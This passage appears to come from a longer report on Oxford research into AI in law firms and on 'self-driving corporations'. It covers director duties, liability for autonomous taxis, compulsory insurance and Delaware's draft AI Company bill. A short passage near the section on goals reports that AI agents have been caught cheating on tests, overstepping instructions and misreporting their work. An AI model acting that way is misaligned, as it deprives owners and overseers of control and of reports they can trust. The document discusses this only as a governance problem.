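Large firms have kept partnership, which is odd if it is such a handicap. American lawyers mostly have no choice, because professional rules stop them from sharing fees or ownership with anyone who isn't a lawyer. England and Wales abolished similar restrictions through the Legal Services Act 2007. By February 2021 there were 1,163 of the new alternative business structures, compared with more than 10,000 law firms. About half had previously been law firms, but most of these were small, and few large firms had followed DWF.

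Armour and his colleagues think this choice is sensible and not just habit. A large firm's most valuable asset is its senior lawyers, who can leave at any time, and a share of the profits and a say in decisions help to keep them. Keeping them matters even more if AI makes them more productive. The firm can buy contract reviews from someone else and still give the advice itself. This explanation fits the facts, but so does a simpler one that many of the lawyers interviewed gave in some form, which is that partners were doing very well and saw no need to change.

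*AI-assisted lawtech*, the project's white paper, reports that only 3% of the law-firm lawyers surveyed had received a day or more of training in data analysis in the previous three years, while 71% wanted some in the next three. Job advertisements are better evidence of what firms would pay for than these stated wishes, and law firms asked for technological skills mainly when hiring non-lawyers.

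The white paper also describes a problem with using clients' data. One firm's contract software could recognise about 30 types of clause when supplied, and the firm had trained it to recognise a couple of hundred more, which it kept to itself. Firms often train their software on clients' contracts, but a client may not want its documents to improve a service that its competitors also use. Some clients asked for a discount in return for the use of their documents. Armour told the University of Oxford that the use of clients' data was perhaps the most significant uncertainty about the technology, and the white paper calls for guidance from regulators.

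### How the findings look after generative AI

The survey closed almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, and some of Armour and his co-authors' reasoning depended on the technology of the time. They assumed that lawyers would have to label many examples before a system could do anything useful. With a current language model, a lawyer can describe the clause she wants in a sentence or two. If setting up and testing the system now costs £3,000 instead of £60,000, the contract review in the earlier example pays for itself after 100 contracts rather than 2,000. That would make such systems affordable for small firms and worth using on small purchases.

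Language models can now do one-off work as well. They can draft an unusual clause and explain it in plain English to a client who has never seen one. Armour and Sako expected both tasks to remain with people for the foreseeable future. They were right about the systems they examined, but overestimated how long the limits would last.

The case for multidisciplinary teams is now harder to judge. A lawyer who can give instructions in ordinary English has less need for a data scientist to prepare examples. But someone still has to measure how many clauses the system misses, and a firm that connects a model to its clients' files needs people who understand security. The link the survey found in 2020 may have weakened for everyday use but lasted for larger systems.

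The argument about partnerships is the most vulnerable to changes in AI, because it depends on AI making senior lawyers more valuable. That follows if software does the reading and people give the advice. If clients become willing to take much of the advice from software too, senior lawyers will be worth less to the firm, and so will a form of ownership designed to keep them. The findings on the problems with clients' data and other specialists' careers should last longer, because those problems do not depend on the type of AI.

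### From research to teaching

The project's ideas about teamwork also influenced Oxford's teaching. Its course in law and computer science has students of the two subjects work in mixed groups. This follows from the view in *Augmented Lawyering* that specialists who work together need enough of each other's vocabulary to cooperate, but need not master each other's subjects. The University's new MSc in Law, Governance and AI extends the subject from lawyers' use of AI to the governance of AI.

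## The essay with Horst Eidenmüller on self-driving corporations

*Self-Driving Corporations?* (Armour and Eidenmüller 2020), first posted online in 2019 and then published in the *Harvard Business Law Review*, considers how AI would change company law as a whole. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that company law now mainly helps investors and managers work together cheaply. As software takes over from managers, they expect the law to focus more on protecting everyone else from companies.

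Horst Eidenmüller was born in Munich and has held a chair in commercial law at Oxford since January 2015. The Oxford Faculty of Law lists his main fields as contract law, company and bankruptcy law, and settling disputes outside court. He has been an arbitrator or mediator in more than 100 commercial disputes. Like Armour, he came to AI from the economic analysis of law; his doctoral thesis was on efficiency as a legal principle. His *List of Publications* includes a 2017 paper on robots and the law, a book on the Brexit negotiations that he and Armour edited that year, and a German version of their essay.

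### What the AI of 2019 could do

Armour and Eidenmüller start with the technology because they thought much legal writing about AI ignored its limits. Nearly all business applications then used supervised learning, which needs many past examples that resemble the new cases. For example, developers often trained software on the emails of Enron, an American energy company, because a regulator had published them. But the emails were nearly twenty years old and written in the American business English of their time, which limited their use for analysing another company's messages.

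AI suited questions that come up often and take much the same form in every company, such as which potential customers to call first. A large company could also train software on its own records and keep the benefit to itself, while a small one usually had to buy software from a supplier that pooled many customers' data. AI was poorly suited to deciding whether to take over a competitor, because a company seldom faces that question and the details are different each time. For this reason, Armour and Eidenmüller wrote that the AI of the day would not replace top executives.

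Armour and Eidenmüller were right about 2019, but language models have since made this forecast out of date, as they did Armour and Sako's about one-off legal work. A current model can read both companies' accounts and contracts and recommend a price, though the advice may be bad.

Some businesses have let AI do more than advise. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Luna, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own, chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. One shop is weak evidence about large companies, but it fits Armour and Eidenmüller's other forecast, that software would first take charge of businesses with a narrow purpose.

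### Fewer decision-makers to supervise

Armour and Eidenmüller expect automation to move agency costs towards the top of the company, and doubt that the total will fall. Suppose a bank employs 50 loan officers, some of whom approve bad loans to earn a bonus. Replacing them with software removes those agency costs, but the executive who decides what the software should treat as a good loan now influences every loan the bank makes. If her bonus depends on this year's lending, she may choose a measure that ignores defaults three years away.

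Enriques and Zetzsche (2019), in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, are more sceptical that technology can cure agency problems. They think its enthusiasts compare perfect machines with imperfect people, and that the key question is whether the person who selects or controls the technology has a conflict of interest. Armour and Eidenmüller cite them and largely agree about companies that people still run. The two pairs disagree about companies with nobody at the top. Enriques and Zetzsche call these "arguably fringe", while Armour and Eidenmüller expect agency problems to matter much less in them. Enriques and Zetzsche are right at least about companies with a controlling shareholder, who could choose software that overpays her for land just as a human manager might.

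Armour and Eidenmüller use "data governance" to mean managing the data, models, goals and organisation that a firm's use of AI depends on. Privacy law, copyright law and the tolerance of staff and customers all limit the data a company can use. Choosing a model includes deciding which mistakes matter most. A bank looking for fraud may want high recall, so that it misses few cases, or high precision, so that most of the customers it flags are fraudsters. Setting goals is difficult because software needs something to measure, and managers may then neglect distant risks and harm to outsiders, a problem the essay calls "dashboard myopia". The firm also has to fit the software into each department's work and give employees a reason to use it.

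Boards have to supervise all this, and Armour and Eidenmüller suggest recruiting directors who understand technology, perhaps to sit on a separate committee. Only 3% of American public companies had a technology committee in 2013. Independent directors often know too little about a company's business to be much help, but Armour and Eidenmüller thought they might be suited to data governance, since AI then dealt with questions that many companies share. That argument is weaker now that AI can also deal with unusual questions.

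Armour and Eidenmüller also want a stricter oversight duty for directors in some cases. They accept Delaware's lenient good-faith test for decisions such as whether to build or buy software, but reject it where poor data governance harms outsiders, for instance by violating their privacy. They expect courts to demand more knowledge of AI from directors over time, even under the existing duty.

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, suggests how such a claim might succeed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenager. After a verdict like that, a board can hardly treat product safety as an ordinary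 business risk, so it would have to monitor that safety. This is a plausible extension of the ice-cream case, but no court has adopted it.

### Companies without human directors

A self-driving corporation is a company in which an AI system makes the top decisions and there are no human directors. Armour and Eidenmüller expected the first ones to be subsidiaries that a parent company would set up for one narrow job, such as holding a bundle of loans or operating a taxi.

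The law in some places might already allow self-driving corporations. Armour and Eidenmüller point out that the Cayman Islands' company statute does not require any director to be human. A company can serve as a director there, but a human who bears responsibility must ultimately represent it, according to Ta (2025) in *Fintech 2025*, so the statute may be less permissive than it seems. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be human, but its statute also lets a corporation's charter depart from management by a board, and on one reading the corporation could have no directors. Britain requires at least one human director. India requires a board made up "only of individuals", according to Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*

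Other lawyers have considered giving an AI system a seat beside human directors. In *The Independence Illusion*, Resnick (2026) discusses a proposal to appoint AI systems as independent directors, and predicts resistance because boards were never meant to be neutral. In *Robots in the boardroom*, Möslein (2025) thinks the law should update directors' duties and make AI decisions more transparent. A mixed board still includes people whom a court can hold responsible, while Armour and Eidenmüller are concerned with what happens when no humans are left on the board.

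### A taxi with its own company

Their main example is a self-driving taxi that belongs to its own company. Software drives the car, takes the bookings and sends the bills. A fleet owner might set up a separate company for every taxi, partly to see how much each one earns and partly to limit what the owner can lose in an accident.

In an invented example, a fleet owner has 200 taxis, each held by a separate company with assets of £40,000. One taxi injures a cyclist, causing her a loss of £500,000. She can claim only against the company that owns that taxi, so she gets £40,000 and bears the other £460,000 herself, while the fleet owner keeps the other 199 taxis. If a single company owned the whole fleet, it would have £8 million and could pay her in full.

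Pro rata shareholder liability would make each shareholder pay a share of the shortfall equal to its stake in the company. If the fleet owner holds 75% of this taxi's company and an outside investor holds 25%, they would owe £345,000 and £115,000. The table compares these results with those under a rule that makes the company buy £300,000 of insurance.

| Rule | Company pays | Insurer pays | Shareholders pay | Cyclist bears |
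|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, no insurance | £40,000 | £0 | £0 | £460,000 |
| Limited liability, £300,000 of insurance | £40,000 | £300,000 | £0 | £160,000 |
| Pro rata shareholder liability | £40,000 | £0 | £460,000 | £0 |

Taxi owners were dividing their fleets this way long before self-driving cars. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), an injured man alleged that a taxi owner had split his cabs among ten companies, with two cabs each and only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", making shareholders pay when they have abused limited liability, but an ordinary accident involves no abuse.

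Armour and Eidenmüller admit that the problem is old but think autonomous software could make it much worse. A company's managers may be personally liable for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful. A company without human managers lacks that restraint. The parent company's directors still answer to its shareholders for setting up the subsidiary, but those shareholders may prefer that someone else pay for the subsidiary's accidents.

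Most countries already require motor insurance, so the taxi is not the most worrying example. The gap is likely to be wider in businesses that don't have to carry insurance.

### Goals in place of loyalty

Armour and Eidenmüller expect the choice of goals to replace agency costs as the central problem of company law. A human manager has her own interests, but an algorithm, they write, acts in neither good nor bad faith and simply optimises "a given goal function", a formula that scores each possible result. If that is right, a company run by software does not need rules against disloyalty, but the wrong formula could do enormous damage. They ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power station with a short-term rise in the share price as its main goal.

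German law requires the managers of a public company to act in its best interests. The phrase is vague, and managers work out most of its meaning as they go. Someone who writes that goal as a formula has to decide in advance how much the share price counts, over how many years, and what happens when profit conflicts with employees' interests. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore expect a fierce political argument about goals. The argument should be easier to settle where companies have to serve only their shareholders.

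Armour and Eidenmüller also expect competition to force companies to replace human directors once software performs better, whatever anyone thinks of the change. Bruner (2020), in *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation*, objects to treating such changes as inevitable. He argues that societies can choose how to develop and use the technology, and need a view of what companies are for to choose well. Armour and Eidenmüller give him some support by accepting that a legislature could continue to require human directors.

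The idea that an algorithm optimises a given goal fits a program that plays Go, because the rules define winning exactly. It fits today's agents much less well. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to produce answers that score well with people or automatic checks. If a shop owner later tells the agent to make a profit within the law, that instruction is not the target it was trained on, and its behaviour depends on both the instruction and the training. Developers have caught agents cheating on tests, overstepping their instructions and misreporting what they did.

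An owner can therefore choose a sensible goal and still get conduct she did not want. This resembles an agency problem, even if the software has no interests of its own, and she will have to pay to monitor it much as she would a human manager. Armour and Eidenmüller were right that goals would matter more, but they underestimated how hard it would be to make software follow them.

### Who should pay when the software breaks the law

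Armour and Eidenmüller propose that before a self-driving corporation can register, its founders should have to declare that the controlling algorithm stays within a range of goals set by law. If the algorithm later strayed outside that range, the authorities would have to close the company. Armour and Eidenmüller do not want officials to decide case by case which companies are socially acceptable, because the uncertainty would deter worthwhile investment. What is now known about AI agents weakens this proposal more than the essay's others, because a declaration about goals reveals little about how an agent will behave.

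Even an algorithm with a proper goal can cause what the essay calls an algorithmic failure, an unlawful act that is triggered by an algorithm and causes physical or financial harm. Armour and Eidenmüller lean towards strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless, over a negligence rule, under which it pays only if it was careless. A well-run taxi will still hit somebody occasionally, and under a negligence rule that person would get nothing. The company would also have no reason to count such accidents when it decides how many trips to run. But strict liability may discourage innovation, so they leave each country to decide how much risk it will accept.

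Armour and Eidenmüller would hold the company that uses the software liable, rather than its supplier, because they think the user can prevent failures most cheaply. They make an exception for self-driving cars, where they consider the manufacturer best placed to prevent accidents. Their argument for user liability was reasonable when companies trained systems on their own data, but it is less convincing now that many companies rent the same few models and cannot inspect or retrain them. Eidenmüller and Wagner (2021) reprint the essay in *Law by Algorithm* alongside a chapter on robots that discusses how control is shifting from users to manufacturers. The case for making suppliers share the liability has grown since then.

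Strict liability does not help the cyclist if the company has only £40,000. A high minimum capital would keep out new businesses, and losses may have used up the money by the time of the accident. Armour and Eidenmüller prefer compulsory insurance, with proof of cover as a condition of registration. Insurers would charge more for dangerous software, which would give the owner a reason to buy safer software. If a taxi with £300,000 of cover has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the cover, the expected annual claim is £300. If less safe software raises the chance to one in 100, the expected claim rises to £3,000.

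Insurance works whether or not the algorithm follows its goal, which makes it a more reliable remedy than the check at registration. But an insurer needs data on past accidents to set a fair price, and a new kind of business has little. One software fault could also cause accidents in all 200 taxis in the same week, whereas an insurer normally relies on most of its customers having no accident at any given time.

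Their main alternative is pro rata shareholder liability, which Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, two of Armour's co-authors on *The Anatomy of Corporate Law*, had argued for in 1991 for all companies that injure people. It gives shareholders a direct reason to care about safety. However, owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies, and if the outside investor in the taxi disappears, the cyclist is £115,000 short. Compulsory insurance avoids the need to trace owners, which seems a good enough reason to put it first.

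### Competition between jurisdictions

Any country that adopts these rules may lose business to one that doesn't, so Armour and Eidenmüller expected a race towards lax rules, at least in the short run. Some countries apply their own company law to any company managed on their territory, wherever it is registered. This offers little protection against a self-driving corporation, because its owners can locate its management wherever the rules are weakest. Armour and Eidenmüller thought worldwide cooperation unlikely and put more hope in binding European Union rules and in model laws from international bodies. They advised Delaware to develop good legal arrangements for AI before other lawmakers stepped in, rather than join the race.

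Delaware is considering something close to a self-driving subsidiary. A draft bill from June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Each AIC would have a single owner, which could be a person or another company, and an AI agent would manage its daily affairs. AICs could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial, could not engage in banking, and would have to tell the people they dealt with that they were part of a test.

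The owner would have to keep the AIC adequately funded, and would lose limited liability for failing to do so or for using the AIC for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. This conditional shareholder liability depends heavily on what "adequately" means. For the taxi, £40,000 might be plenty for repairs but far too little for a serious injury. A committee would also choose which companies to admit. Armour and Eidenmüller opposed that sort of discretion for ordinary registration, but it is easier to defend in a short trial.

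The proposal's supporters talk about competition much as the essay predicted. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that the activity will move offshore if it has no home in the United States. A state senator welcomed the prospect of getting ahead of other states in a statement from Delaware News. Spotlight Delaware reports that applicants could ask the committee to exempt them from any state regulation, though Delaware has not simply chosen lax rules.

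The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a conflict of interest, because Patibanda-Sanchez would help run the trial as Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts an AIC would protect its owner from liability as intended, and asks why anyone would want it to. In October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

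The bill was still a draft in mid-November 2026, and Jenkins expected it to be introduced in 2027. Quinn reports that under the bill, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records AICs give to regulators. If that provision survives, outside researchers may struggle to learn how often AICs cause harm and whether their victims are paid.
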